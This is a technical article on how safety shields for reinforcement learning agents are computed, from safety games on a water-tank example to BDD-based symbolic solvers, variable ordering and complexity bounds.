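# Algorithms and tools for computing safety shields over large state spaces

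## What a shield is and why computing one becomes expensive

A safety shield is a runtime component that allows a learning agent to take only actions after which it can still satisfy a given safety property. Shields are used mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, adjusting its choices to collect more reward over time. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it will try harmful actions as well as useful ones.

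A shield blocks an agent's harmful actions before they happen. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey, points out that penalizing such actions gives no guarantee of safety, even once the agent has finished learning. To find out which actions to block, a program solves a two-player safety game in advance, in which the agent tries to stay in safe states forever and the environment tries to force it out. Since the environment plays as an opponent, the shield's guarantee covers everything the environment could do according to the model, however unlikely. Solving the game can take a lot of computation because it grows exponentially with the number of variables, safety properties and agents, and much of the research on shields is about coping with that growth.

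### From a rule and a model to a shield

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), which adapted a 2015 proposal for enforcing safety properties on running systems in general. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, while between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open and none if it is closed. The agent sets the valve once a second and tries to learn which settings save heating energy. It must never let the tank run dry or overflow, and it must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve.

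The construction needs two inputs. One is a specification automaton, a finite automaton that reads the run so far and enters an error state when the safety property is broken. Designers usually write the property as a formula of linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", and a program translates the formula. Half of the three-second rule reads

$$G((\mathit{open} \wedge X\,\mathit{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\mathit{close} \wedge XXX\,\mathit{close}),$$

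that is, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The resulting automaton has six states besides the error state. They record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or long enough to change again.

The other input is an abstraction, a finite model that includes every behaviour of the environment relevant to safety. For the tank, it has 100 states, one for each one-litre band of the water level. The level may stay in its band or rise by one or two bands when the valve is open, and may stay or fall by one band when the valve is closed. The abstraction omits energy use, which does not affect safety.

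Each state of the product game pairs one state of the specification automaton with one state of the abstraction, and both change when the agent sets the valve and the water level responds. Six times 100 gives 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all pairs with a broken rule into a single error state, and all pairs in which the tank has deviated from the abstraction into a single "paradise" state, which counts as a win for the agent. These two states bring the total to 602.

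The order of moves matters here. In their formal definition, the environment moves before the agent, but when they discuss the tank, they check an action against every observation that may follow it, which means the agent moves first. Alechina and Logan also use the agent-first order in their lecture notes *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*.

Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The solver works backwards from the error state. In each round it applies the controllable predecessor, an operator that maps a set of states to the states from which the agent can force the next state into that set. A state where the tank holds 1 to 2 litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds is lost, because opening the valve breaks the three-second rule and keeping it closed may let the level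 fall below 1 litre, which the automaton treats as running dry. One round later, the solver discards the state with 2 to 3 litres and a valve closed for one second, because the only legal move may lead to the state just discarded. With 3 to 4 litres and a valve that has been open for a long time, closing the valve may lead to this second discarded state, but leaving it open is safe. The state therefore stays in the winning region, and the shield only blocks closing the valve there.

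The most permissive shield allows every action whose possible successors all lie in the winning region. With $W$ for the winning region and $\delta(g,a,l)$ for the state that follows $g$ after action $a$ and observation $l$, the allowed actions in $g$ are

$$\{\,a : \delta(g,a,l) \in W \text{ for every observation } l\,\}.$$

For the tank, this gives two limits that we can check by hand. Closing the valve means three seconds without inflow and a loss of up to 3 litres, so the shield allows it only when the level is at least 4. Opening the valve can add up to 6 litres, so the shield blocks it above 93. In the longer 2017 version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shield can either give the agent the list of allowed actions before each decision or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

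Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. If it blocks an action, then within the abstraction the environment can force a violation afterwards. One can construct an environment that is consistent with everything observed so far and gives each behaviour in the abstraction a non-zero probability. In that environment, the action risks a violation whatever the agent does later. The model doesn't rule out that environment, so the shield has to block the action.

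The proof is relative to the abstraction. Ten-litre bands would shrink the tank's game tenfold, but a model that records only the band must allow for a drop of a whole band every second, since the level might be just above the band's lower edge. Three seconds with the valve closed could then lower the level by three bands, and the same applies to rises in the level. When I work through this game by hand, the shield forbids closing the valve below 40 litres and opening it at 60 or above, instead of 4 and 93. It would still be safe, but it would take away much of the agent's freedom to find a cheap way of heating water.

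The paradise state has a further weakness. If the real tank behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, the agent counts as having won the game, and the shield no longer protects anything. Alshiekh and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agent only has to play correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction. Alechina and Logan call the choice debatable. Either way, an abstraction that leaves out a real behaviour to save states loses the guarantee, while one that only represents behaviour less precisely makes the shield less permissive.

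### How the game grows

A computer solves a game with 602 states in well under a second. The first thing that makes the game larger is the set of properties the shield must enforce. A rule that only constrains the present moment, such as the bounds on the water level, needs a specification automaton with a single state besides the error state, as the longer version notes. With the bounds alone, the tank's game would have about 100 states, and the three-second rule multiplies that by six. A sixty-second rule would need 120 automaton states and bring the game to 12,000. Alechina and Logan give the automaton's worst-case size as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the automaton for the tank's formula is far smaller than that.

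Adding components enlarges the game even more. Suppose one shield has to monitor $k$ tanks of this kind. A state of the joint game must record the state of every tank, so there are $600^k$ states. The number of transitions grows faster still. Each state of a single tank has roughly five transitions that agree with the abstraction, three for an open valve and two for a closed one. This makes about 3,000 transitions for one tank and $3{,}000^k$ for $k$ tanks.

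| Tanks | States | Transitions | Winning region at one bit per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 3,000 | 75 bytes |
| 2 | 360,000 | 9 million | 45 kilobytes |
| 3 | 216 million | 27 billion | 27 megabytes |
| 4 | about 130 billion | 81 trillion | 16 gigabytes |

A solver that processed ten million transitions a second would take about a second for two tanks, 45 minutes for three and about three months for four. Faster hardware is of limited help, since a fifth tank would multiply the work by another 3,000.

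This calculation overstates the difficulty if the tanks are independent, because four separate games with 2,400 states in total then give the same protection as the joint game. The joint game becomes necessary when a rule links the tanks, for example because one pump can feed only two open valves at a time. Realistic problems tend to fall between these cases, with many components and a few links, and much of the challenge is to account for the links without computing over the whole product state space.

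The number of states multiplies in the same way when the components are moving agents. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to successor states with given probabilities. Each state records the position of every agent and whose turn it is. They attribute the growth in states mostly to the number of agents. The dots would add even more states, since each one is either present or eaten and so doubles the total, but they affect only the score. Leaving them out cuts the model of the classic maze from roughly $10^{50}$ states, but still leaves about $10^{12}$.

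### Building, solving, storing and consulting

"Computing a shield is expensive" can mean four things, and a method that lowers one of these costs may raise another.

The first step is to build the game. Someone writes the abstraction, a program translates the property into an automaton, and an explicit-state method, which stores and visits states one by one, then enumerates the pairs. Building the game can exhaust the memory before any solving begins. Writing the abstraction also takes considerable human effort. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, name modelling as one of the two barriers that have kept shields out of ordinary practice, because removing detail from a model while preserving the guarantee takes skill.

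A safety game can be solved in time linear in its size, so the difficulty comes from how large the game is. Few problems in software or circuit verification are this easy. An explicit solver can keep, for each state, a count of the actions that are still safe. When the solver finds that one of these actions could lead to a lost state, it lowers the count by one, and when the count reaches zero, the state is lost too. The running time is linear because the solver handles each transition a bounded number of times. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives a bound of *O(m)* for *m* transitions, and *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the equivalent bound for states and transitions combined.

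Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014), who describe the synthesis tool *AbsSynthe*, contrast the linear bound with the case where the input is a circuit that describes the game. The problem is then complete for EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, so no algorithm runs in polynomial time on all such circuits, even if it never unfolds the game. A circuit with 40 one-bit memory cells describes up to $2^{40}$ states, about a trillion. Some algorithms may still be fast on the circuits engineers actually write. Symbolic methods, which represent whole sets of states by formulas or diagrams and operate on the sets, depend on this possibility.

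The shield also has to be stored. In the 2018 construction, the states of the shield are the states of the game, so the shield has as many states as the full product. Four tanks have 16 joint valve settings, and a table with one bit per state and setting takes about 260 gigabytes, sixteen times as much as the winning region alone. Probabilistic shields need more space because they store a number for each action instead of a bit. The library TempestPy, which Pranger and Könighofer present, computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the values. At eight bytes per value, the table for four tanks would take more than 16 terabytes. In return, as Jansen and colleagues observe, a lookup table lets the user change the permitted level of risk during operation without recomputing anything.

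The system consults the shield at every step the agent takes. With a table, this requires little computation. The system translates the current observation into a state of the abstraction, updates the state of the specification automaton and reads an entry. A compressed shield may take longer to read. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) skips the table and computes the safety of the next few actions while the agent is already moving, because the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially in the dimensions of states and actions. This adds overhead during operation, and the computation has to finish before the agent's next decision.

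### What "billions of states" refers to

In their 2025 survey in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current approaches handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may involve far more. They list computational effort among the drawbacks of shielding because a realistic environment may have a very large number of states even after the designer has removed everything irrelevant to safety.

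For its figure of billions of states, the survey cites the work on probabilistic shields by Jansen and colleagues. The trillion-state Pac-Man model in the 2018 version of that work exceeds this figure, but no single computation covered all of its states. The program looked ten steps ahead from one decision at a time and treated the ghosts separately, so it checked a great many models of about a million states each. This is a real achievement and a sensible approach for a game like Pac-Man, but it differs from solving one safety game with a billion states for an unlimited future, which the tank's guarantee would require at that size.

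However, Pranger and Könighofer, who co-wrote the survey, said in 2026 that their tool Tempest still does all its shield computations on explicit-state models, which restricts shielding to small state spaces. They plan to address this with symbolic model checking.

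## Solving a safety game with binary decision diagrams

A symbolic solver represents each set of states as a Boolean formula that is true only for the states in the set, and it computes the winning region by operating on these formulas. Most solvers store the formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that can stay small even when the set is very large. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest between five tools that construct controllers from safety specifications, most of which used BDDs.

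The method is easiest to follow on a game small enough to solve by hand. In this example, a water tank has levels 0 to 7, of which 1 to 6 are safe. In each step, the agent first opens or closes the valve, or leaves it as it is. An open valve then raises the level by 0, 1 or 2, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1, but the level always stays between 0 and 7. After switching the valve, the agent must leave it in its new position for one more step, and the valve is locked until that step ends. A state consists of the level, the valve's position and whether the valve is locked, which gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 states, 24 of which have a safe level.

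### Turning the game into Boolean variables

Bryant's survey *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (1992) encodes each element of a set of $N$ elements in $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ bits. The tank has 32 states, so each one takes five bits. Three bits, $x_2x_1x_0$, hold the level as a binary number. The other two describe the valve: $v$ is 1 if it is open, and $\mathit{lock}$ is 1 if it is locked. The agent's action is one more bit, $a$, which is 1 for "open".

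Two bits, $e_1$ and $e_0$, encode the environment's move. If the valve is open, the level rises by $e_1+e_0$, and if it is closed, the level falls by $e_0$. Every combination of bits represents a real move. When the valve is open, two of the four combinations raise the level by one, but this duplication is harmless. If some combinations represent no move, the modeller has to exclude them. Otherwise the solver will account for moves that cannot happen, and the shield will block safe actions.

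The rules of the game become formulas over these bits and a second copy of the state bits, marked with a prime, for the next state. Three of the rules read

$$v' \leftrightarrow a, \qquad \mathit{lock}' \leftrightarrow (a \oplus v), \qquad \mathit{lock} \rightarrow (a \leftrightarrow v).$$

The new valve position is the one the agent chose. The valve is locked in the next state if the agent has just changed its position, since $\oplus$ is true when its two sides differ. The third formula defines which actions are legal by requiring the agent to repeat the current position when the valve is locked. The formulas for the three bits of the new level implement binary addition and subtraction. The conjunction of the five next-state formulas is the transition relation $T$. It has 13 variables: five for the current state, one for the action, two for the environment's move and five for the next state.

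This construction builds the product game without enumerating pairs of states. The bits $v$ and $\mathit{lock}$ come from the specification automaton, the level bits come from the abstraction, and a conjunction joins the two parts. The same method works for several tanks. With $k$ tanks of this size, there are $32^k$ states but only $5k$ state bits, and the list of rules grows in proportion to $k$. The four larger tanks of the previous section have 130 billion joint states and need 40 bits.

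Some encodings use more bits to save work elsewhere. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of benchmarks about washing tanks that share water pipes. Their encoding translates the rules into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible runs on the same input, and gives each automaton state its own bit. The bit is on whenever some run could have reached that state by now. This avoids converting the automaton to a deterministic one, which can be exponentially larger.

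### How a diagram represents a set

A BDD evaluates a formula one variable at a time. Each inner node tests a variable and has one outgoing edge for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Following the edges from the top leads to an end node marked with the formula's value, 0 or 1. The variables come in the same order on every path. Bryant reduces such a graph with three rules: merge end nodes with the same value, merge inner nodes that test the same variable and have the same successors, and remove any node whose two edges lead to the same node.

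The diagram for the tank's safe set, for example, has only five inner nodes. Suppose it tests $x_2$ first. If $x_2$ is 0, the level is between 0 and 3, and only level 0 has to be ruled out, so the diagram tests $x_1$ and, if that is also 0, $x_0$. If $x_2$ is 1, the level is between 4 and 7, and two similar tests rule out level 7. The bits $v$ and $\mathit{lock}$ don't appear because they don't affect whether a level is safe.

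Each further variable that doesn't affect whether a state is in the set would double the number of states in the set without changing the diagram. A finer scale would add few nodes. If the level had ten bits instead of three, with only the lowest and highest of its 1,024 values unsafe, the same construction would give 19 nodes.

For a fixed variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram. Different formulas that describe the same set therefore produce the same diagram, so the solver can check whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams. The empty set is a single terminal node labeled 0. Reduced diagrams can still be large, and their size can depend heavily on the variable order.

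### Conjunction and quantification

To intersect two sets, the solver takes the conjunction of their formulas using Bryant's *apply* algorithm, which moves down both diagrams together. At each pair of nodes, it picks whichever variable comes first in the order, computes the conjunction for the value 0 and again for the value 1, and joins the two results with a new node. It skips the new node if the results are equal or if the same node already exists. The algorithm stores finished pairs in a table so that it handles each pair only once. For diagrams with $m_f$ and $m_g$ nodes, the work and the size of the result are therefore both at most proportional to $m_f m_g$.

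The safe set is the conjunction of "the level is at least 1" and "the level is at most 6". Each of these has a diagram with three inner nodes, one per level bit, and both diagrams start with $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0, the level is at most 6, so the result is the two remaining nodes of "at least 1". If $x_2$ is 1, the level is at least 1, so the result is the two remaining nodes of "at most 6". A new top node joins the two pairs, which completes the five-node diagram after a single step.

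Quantification removes a variable from a formula. It uses two copies of the formula, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1:

$$\exists x\, f = f|_{x=0} \vee f|_{x=1}, \qquad \forall x\, f = f|_{x=0} \wedge f|_{x=1}.$$

To fix a variable in a BDD, the program only has to redirect each edge that leads to a test of that variable to the successor for the chosen value and then reduce the graph again. Suppose the valve is open and the solver is computing the levels $x$ from which the tank cannot overflow in this step. The condition $x + e_1 + e_0 \le 6$ must hold for all values of $e_1$ and $e_0$. Removing $e_0$ gives the conjunction of $x + e_1 \le 6$ and $x + e_1 \le 5$, which simplifies to $x + e_1 \le 5$. Removing $e_1$ in the same way leaves $x \le 4$.

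Deciding a game requires both quantifiers, "exists" for the agent's choice and "for all" for the environment's. Jacobs and colleagues give this as one reason why synthesis tools usually rely on BDDs. Quantifying one variable takes at most on the order of $m_f^2$ steps, according to Bryant, but the result may be larger than the original diagram, and the next operation has to start from it. Tools therefore try to remove many variables in one pass. *Multi-variable Quantification of BDDs in External Memory using Nested Sweeping (Extended Paper)* (2024) presents a recursive algorithm for this operation, which it describes as key to using BDDs in symbolic model checking.

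### Computing the winning region

The solver starts with the safe set $W_0$ and repeatedly removes the states in which the agent cannot be sure of staying inside the current set. With $\delta(s,a,e)$ for the state that follows $s$ after a legal action $a$ and an environment move $e$, the rule is

$$W_{k+1} = W_0 \cap \{\, s : \exists a\ \forall e\ \ \delta(s,a,e) \in W_k \,\}.$$

The set in braces is the controllable predecessor of $W_k$. As an operation on diagrams, it is

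$$\exists a\,\bigl(\mathit{legal}(s,a) \wedge \forall e\ \exists s'\,(T(s,a,e,s') \wedge W_k(s'))\bigr).$$

Working from the inside out, the solver renames the variables of $W_k$ to their primed copies, conjoins the result with $T$, and removes the five next-state bits, then the two environment bits, and finally the action bit. Some tools substitute the next-state formulas directly instead of building $T$. Either way, the solver processes all 32 states at once and produces a diagram over the five state bits.

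The first round starts with $W_0$, the 24 states with a safe level. If the valve is locked open, the level may rise by 2, which is unsafe from levels 5 and 6, so the solver removes those two states. If the valve is locked closed, the level may fall by 1, which is unsafe from level 1, so the solver removes that state. If the valve is unlocked, the agent can open it at levels 1 to 4 and close it at levels 5 and 6, so all 12 of these states stay in this round. This leaves 21 states in $W_1$.

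In the second round, the solver checks whether the agent can stay inside these 21 states. The remaining locked states stay in the set because a locked valve unlocks after one step and the solver has removed no unlocked state at a safe level. At level 1, the agent must open an unlocked closed valve, which leads to a valve locked open at level 1, 2 or 3, and all three states are still in the set. At level 5 or 6, the agent must close an unlocked open valve, which leads to a valve locked closed at a level between 4 and 6. In the other unlocked states, the agent can leave the valve alone. The solver removes no states, so $W_2 = W_1$ is the winning region.

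The diagram for this region has 11 inner nodes if it tests $\mathit{lock}$ first, then $v$ and then the level bits. The set has shrunk from 24 states to 21, but its diagram has grown from five nodes to 11 because it now has to distinguish an unlocked valve from the two kinds of locked valve. A diagram's size depends on how irregular the set is, which has little to do with how many states it contains. The new diagram still contains all five nodes of the safe set's diagram and reuses four of them for the locked cases.

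The sets can only shrink from round to round, because $W_1$ is part of $W_0$, and if the agent can force the next state into one set, it can also force it into any set that contains the first. Brenguier and colleagues use this property and a standard fixed-point theorem to show that such an iteration always ends with the right answer on a finite game. $W_k$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps, so from any state outside $W_k$ the environment can force a violation within $k$ steps. Once the set stops changing, the agent has an action in every remaining state that keeps it inside the set, so it can stay safe forever.

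### When the environment moves first

Many solvers for safety games come from hardware design, where the order of moves is usually the reverse. Their common input format is an extension of AIGER, a text format for circuits. As Jacobs (2014), in *Extended AIGER Format for Synthesis*, lays out, a file lists the circuit's inputs, its latches (one-bit memory cells), its logic gates and a single output that must stay 0. Inputs whose names begin with "controllable_" belong to the agent, and all others belong to the environment. A solution is a circuit that computes the controllable inputs from the latches and the other inputs. The agent therefore sees the environment's current move before it responds, and the quantifiers change places:

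$$\{\, s : \forall e\ \exists a\ \ \delta(s,a,e) \in W \,\}.$$

Competition tools usually compute the set of states from which the environment can win. They start with the error states and repeatedly add states in which the environment has a move that leads into this set whatever the agent replies. From each state of a safety game, one of the two players can force a win, so the remaining states are the agent's winning region.

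Moving second never hurts the agent and can change who wins. If an error occurs whenever the agent's bit differs from the environment's, the agent always wins if it moves second and always loses if it moves first. In the tank, the winning region is the same 21 states in both orders, because an agent with a locked valve has no choice to make, but the shield still depends on the order. Suppose the valve is closed and unlocked at level 3. An agent that moves first must not open it, since the level might rise to 5 with the valve locked open. An agent that moves second may open it if it knows the level would rise by only 1.

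A shield computed for the wrong order of moves can therefore be unsafe. If the agent has to set the valve before it knows how much water will flow, a shield from the hardware-style game relies on information the agent doesn't have yet. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) note in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* that a small modification lets the other player move first. One way is to store the agent's choice in an extra latch and let the water respond one step later. For the tank, this doubles the number of states to 64.

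### Reading off the shield

Written as a relation between states and actions, the most permissive shield is

$$R(s,a) = W(s) \wedge \mathit{legal}(s,a) \wedge \forall e\ \ W(\delta(s,a,e)).$$

Apart from the condition $W(s)$, this is the formula from the fixed-point computation before the solver removes the action bit. The solver has built nearly all of it by the last round and only has to keep it. For the tank, the relation permits these actions:

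| Valve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, unlocked | open | open or close | close | close | close | close |
| Open, unlocked | open | open | open or close | open or close | close | close |
| Closed, locked | lost | close | close | close | close | close |
| Open, locked | open | open | open | open | lost | lost |

"Open" and "close" include leaving the valve as it is. The agent may switch an unlocked closed valve to open only at level 1 or 2. From level 3, the water could rise to level 5 while the valve is locked open, which is a losing state. Similarly, the agent may close an unlocked open valve only at level 3 or above.

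The table contains 24 pairs of a state and an action for 21 states, so the agent has a choice in three of them. A controller needs only one action per state, and any of the $2^3 = 8$ ways of settling the three open cases gives a controller that is safe forever. Hardware synthesis tools settle them so as to make the circuit small. Brenguier and colleagues do this one controllable bit at a time. Where only one value is safe, they keep it, and everywhere else they let the BDD software choose a value that simplifies the diagram. In the tank, only one action is safe in 18 states, and the software may choose freely in the other 14, including the 11 states outside the winning region that the controller will never enter.

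Reducing the permissive relation to a single strategy would prevent a learning agent from finding out which safe behaviour earns more reward, because the shield would allow exactly one action in every state. If keeping the tank fairly full saved energy, an agent with the permissive relation could discover this by trying both actions at levels 3 and 4.

Safety properties are unusual because a single relation covers every safe strategy. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, note that if a safety specification has any controller, it has a unique one that is maximally permissive and never leaves the agent without an action. They add that other kinds of specification lack this feature, including liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens. Suppose the agent must open a valve at some point. Waiting one more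 step never prevents the agent from opening it later, so a shield that permits every harmless action would permit waiting in every state, and the agent could wait forever.

A shield that replaces unsafe actions needs a single strategy in addition to the relation. It uses the relation to decide whether to step in, and the strategy to choose a safe replacement for the agent's action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes a theorem that such a shield interferes no more than it must, whichever deterministic winning strategy supplies the replacements. The choice of strategy can affect the reward, but not safety or how often the shield steps in at a given state.

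The relation is itself a BDD, with six variables for the tank. To check an action, the system follows one path from the top, testing each variable at most once. Four of the larger tanks, for which the previous section's table took up 260 gigabytes, would need at most 44 tests, 40 for the state and four for the valves. The diagram still has to fit in memory, however, and could in principle be as large as the table or larger.

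### How hard the problem is in general

Zhu and colleagues also solve an explicit game in linear time, but instead of counting safe actions, they translate the game into a Horn formula, a restricted kind of Boolean formula that a program can decide in linear time. However, the formula grows as fast as the game. In their experiments, the explicit method outperformed existing synthesis tools on small specifications, and their BDD-based method performed best overall.

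Solving a safety game described by a circuit is complete for EXP (also called EXPTIME). The problem is in EXP because a program can unfold the circuit's $n$ latches into at most $2^n$ states and solve the explicit game with the linear algorithm. It is EXP-hard because a small circuit can simulate a very long computation in which two opponents take turns making choices, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these games would give one for every problem in EXP. Some problems in EXP are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so these games have none either. The same claim about NP-complete problems depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP.

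Even when the game is given as a small BDD, solving it can take time exponential in the size of the diagram in the worst case. *The Complexity of Problems on Graphs Represented as OBDDs* (1999) shows that deciding whether one player can force the other into a target set is complete for exponential time when a BDD describes the graph. A safety game is the same problem from the environment's point of view. Without an opponent, the problem is to decide whether a path to the target exists, which is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

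Some games with small diagrams therefore require exponentially large diagrams during the computation or exponentially many rounds. The number of rounds can be exponential even when every diagram is small. One example is a game with an $n$-bit timer that counts down by one each step, that the agent cannot stop, and that causes an error at zero. After $k$ rounds, the solver has removed the values up to $k$. A diagram for "the timer is above $k$" never needs more than $n$ nodes, but the solver needs about $2^n$ rounds to determine that every state is lost, which is about a trillion rounds for a 40-bit timer.

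Games that arise in practice are often much easier. Brenguier and colleagues ran their BDD-based tool on 534 benchmark circuits with a time limit of 500 seconds, and it failed to decide whether the agent could win for fewer than 30 of them. They say their algorithm can handle circuits with several tens of latches and a few hundred gates, so the same games written out explicitly could have billions of states or more. The plain fixed-point computation was usually the fastest version. One exception was a family of circuits in which the environment can increment a counter and the agent has to reset it at the right moment. On these circuits, a version that first solves simplified games got further within the time limit. They suggest this may be because the set of reachable states is enormous while the winning strategy is simple.

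## What determines whether the diagrams stay small

The running time of a BDD-based solver depends on the size of its diagrams and the number of rounds, and only indirectly on the number of states. *FeynmanDD* (2025) notes that once a function has a compact diagram, many questions about it can be answered in time polynomial in the number of nodes, even ones that are otherwise computationally hard. How quickly a shield can be computed therefore depends largely on whether the sets of states involved have compact diagrams.

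### Independent tanks, linked tanks and multiplication

The winning region of the small tank in the previous section contains 21 states, and its diagram has 11 inner nodes. Suppose one shield monitors $k$ such tanks, no rule links them, and the variable order lists all five bits of one tank before those of the next. To build the joint winning region, the solver redirects every edge that leads to the end node 1 in the first tank's diagram to the top of the second tank's diagram, and repeats this for the remaining tanks. Each tank multiplies the number of states by 21 but adds only 11 nodes, so the joint diagram represents $21^k$ states with $11k$ nodes. For ten tanks, that is 110 nodes for about 17 trillion states.

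A different order can make the diagram grow exponentially with the number of tanks. Each tank is unlocked, locked open or locked closed, and each case allows a different range of levels. If the order lists the lock and valve bits of all the tanks before any of the level bits, the diagram needs a separate node for every combination of cases. This makes at least $3^k$ nodes for $k$ tanks, or 59,049 for ten tanks.

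Diagrams can stay small even when a rule links the tanks. If a shared pump can feed only two open valves at a time, the diagram for the safe set has to track whether 0, 1 or 2 of the valves checked so far are open, which takes up to three copies of each tank's part. By my count, this comes to at most 18 nodes per tank, compared with five without the rule, and the total still grows in proportion to the number of tanks.

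Some functions need large diagrams under every variable order. Bryant proved that the middle bits of the product of two $n$-bit numbers always need exponentially many nodes in $n$. The middle bits depend on many pairs of input bits, one from each number. Any cut through the order separates many of these pairs, so the diagram needs separate nodes for exponentially many combinations of the bits above the cut.

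Multipliers were also a practical limit in the 2014 synthesis competition, where Jacobs and colleagues gave each tool 5,000 seconds per benchmark. BDD-based tools solved the multiplier benchmark of size 11, but none solved sizes 12 to 16. More time would probably have helped little, since most tools took no more than 600 seconds on 90 to 95% of the benchmarks they solved.

### Finding a good variable order

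Many safety rules compare two positions, for example to keep a robot out of a cell that another object occupies. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, each position takes 20 bits. If the variable order alternates between the bits of the two positions, the diagram can compare the bits one pair at a time and needs about 60 nodes. If all the robot's bits come first, the diagram needs a separate node for each of the robot's $2^{20}$ positions, which is over a million. *XBDD* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of exponential bound for a closely related function.

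Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, so BDD packages use heuristics that change the order while the solver runs. A common one, sifting, moves one variable at a time through the possible positions by swapping it with its neighbours, then leaves it where the diagrams were smallest. Each swap changes nodes at only two adjacent levels.

According to Jacobs and colleagues, solvers that never reorder variables are usually not competitive, though reordering also takes up much of the running time. The choice of heuristic seems to matter less. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (Jacobs, Khalimov and colleagues, 2016) reports on a contest with 234 benchmarks and a time limit of 3,600 seconds. The solver SafetySynth solved 164 benchmarks with one reordering heuristic and 163 with another. A single copy of AbsSynthe solved 145, while four copies running in parallel with different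 heuristics solved 141. The four copies shared one machine, so competition for memory may explain the lower total.

### Avoiding one large transition relation

The diagram for the transition relation $T$ can be too large to build. Three of the four BDD-based tools in the 2014 competition therefore split it into one function per latch for the latch's next value. To find the controllable predecessor, they take the formula for the current set and replace each next-state variable with its function. With the tank's valve open, for example, "the next level is at most 6" becomes $x+e_1+e_0 \le 6$. This removes the tank's five next-state bits, so the solver's formulas have at most eight variables instead of 13.

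Some latches only store the previous value of another variable. The tank's valve bit, for instance, stores the agent's last action. For these latches, the solver only has to replace one variable with another, which is simpler.

Brenguier and colleagues found that substitution works well when $T$ is large and the computation ends after a few rounds. If there are many rounds, building $T$ once can be faster because every round reuses it. Substitution generally did better on their benchmarks.

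The 2014 competition provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The three tools that split the relation solved 536, 539 and 542 of the 569 benchmarks, while Basil, which built it whole, solved 520. However, Basil alone solved four benchmarks about robot arms on an assembly line, and the tools also differed in other ways.

If a solver keeps $T$ as a list of smaller relations, it can also remove variables early. When $f$ does not contain $x$,

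$$\exists x\,(f \wedge g) = f \wedge \exists x\, g.$$

With ten tanks, the next-state bits of the first tank appear only in the current set and in that tank's own part of $T$. The solver can conjoin these two and remove the bits before bringing in the second tank. This keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller than conjoining all ten parts first would. But the solver must not move the agent's "exists" past the environment's "for all", since this would change which player moves first.

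Some packages can conjoin and quantify in a single operation, without storing the full conjunction. *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (Sølvsten and van de Pol, 2025) cites earlier work in which this roughly halved the running time. Simple BDD Solver, a program of about 300 lines that solved the most benchmarks in the 2014 competition, rearranges its formula to use this operation. The competition results don't show how much this helped, because tools without the operation did almost as well.

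### Reusing earlier results

*Apply* stores finished results in a table called a cache. Without the cache, it would process a shared node once for every path that leads to it, and the number of paths can be exponential in the number of nodes.

The cache helps only while it keeps its entries. When memory runs short, a package deletes unused nodes and may have to empty the cache as well. Sølvsten and van de Pol found that BuDDy, a widely used package, needed more than 12 hours for a single step on one large model when it had less than 12 gigabytes of memory, because it kept losing results and computing them again. Some game solvers therefore delete diagrams as soon as they no longer need them. This also speeds up reordering, which would otherwise take the unused diagrams into account.

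### Solving a coarser game first

AbsSynthe and Simple BDD Solver can also start with a simpler game, which may be enough to determine who wins. They hide some of the state bits, so each state of the simpler game stands for many states of the original. At every step, one of the players chooses which of these states the game is in.

If the environment chooses, the coarser game underestimates the agent's power, so an agent that wins it also wins the original game. If the agent chooses, the coarser game overestimates the agent's power, so an agent that loses it also loses the original. If the agent loses when the environment chooses but wins when the agent chooses, the solver has to refine the game by revealing more detail.

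Suppose the solver hides the tank's $\mathit{lock}$ bit. If the environment chooses the bit's value, it can treat the valve as locked in every step and keep it closed until the tank runs dry. If the agent chooses the value, the valve is never locked, and the agent can keep the level between 1 and 6. The coarser game therefore doesn't determine whether the agent can keep the tank safe, so the solver has to reveal the bit.

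Hiding works better if the details don't affect who wins. Suppose a weather model with 20 more bits determines how much water flows in. The exact winning region depends on these bits, because being locked open at level 5 is safe if the model is about to produce a dry spell. But the agent can keep the tank safe whatever the weather, so the solver can hide all 20 bits, let the environment choose the inflow, and still find that the agent wins.

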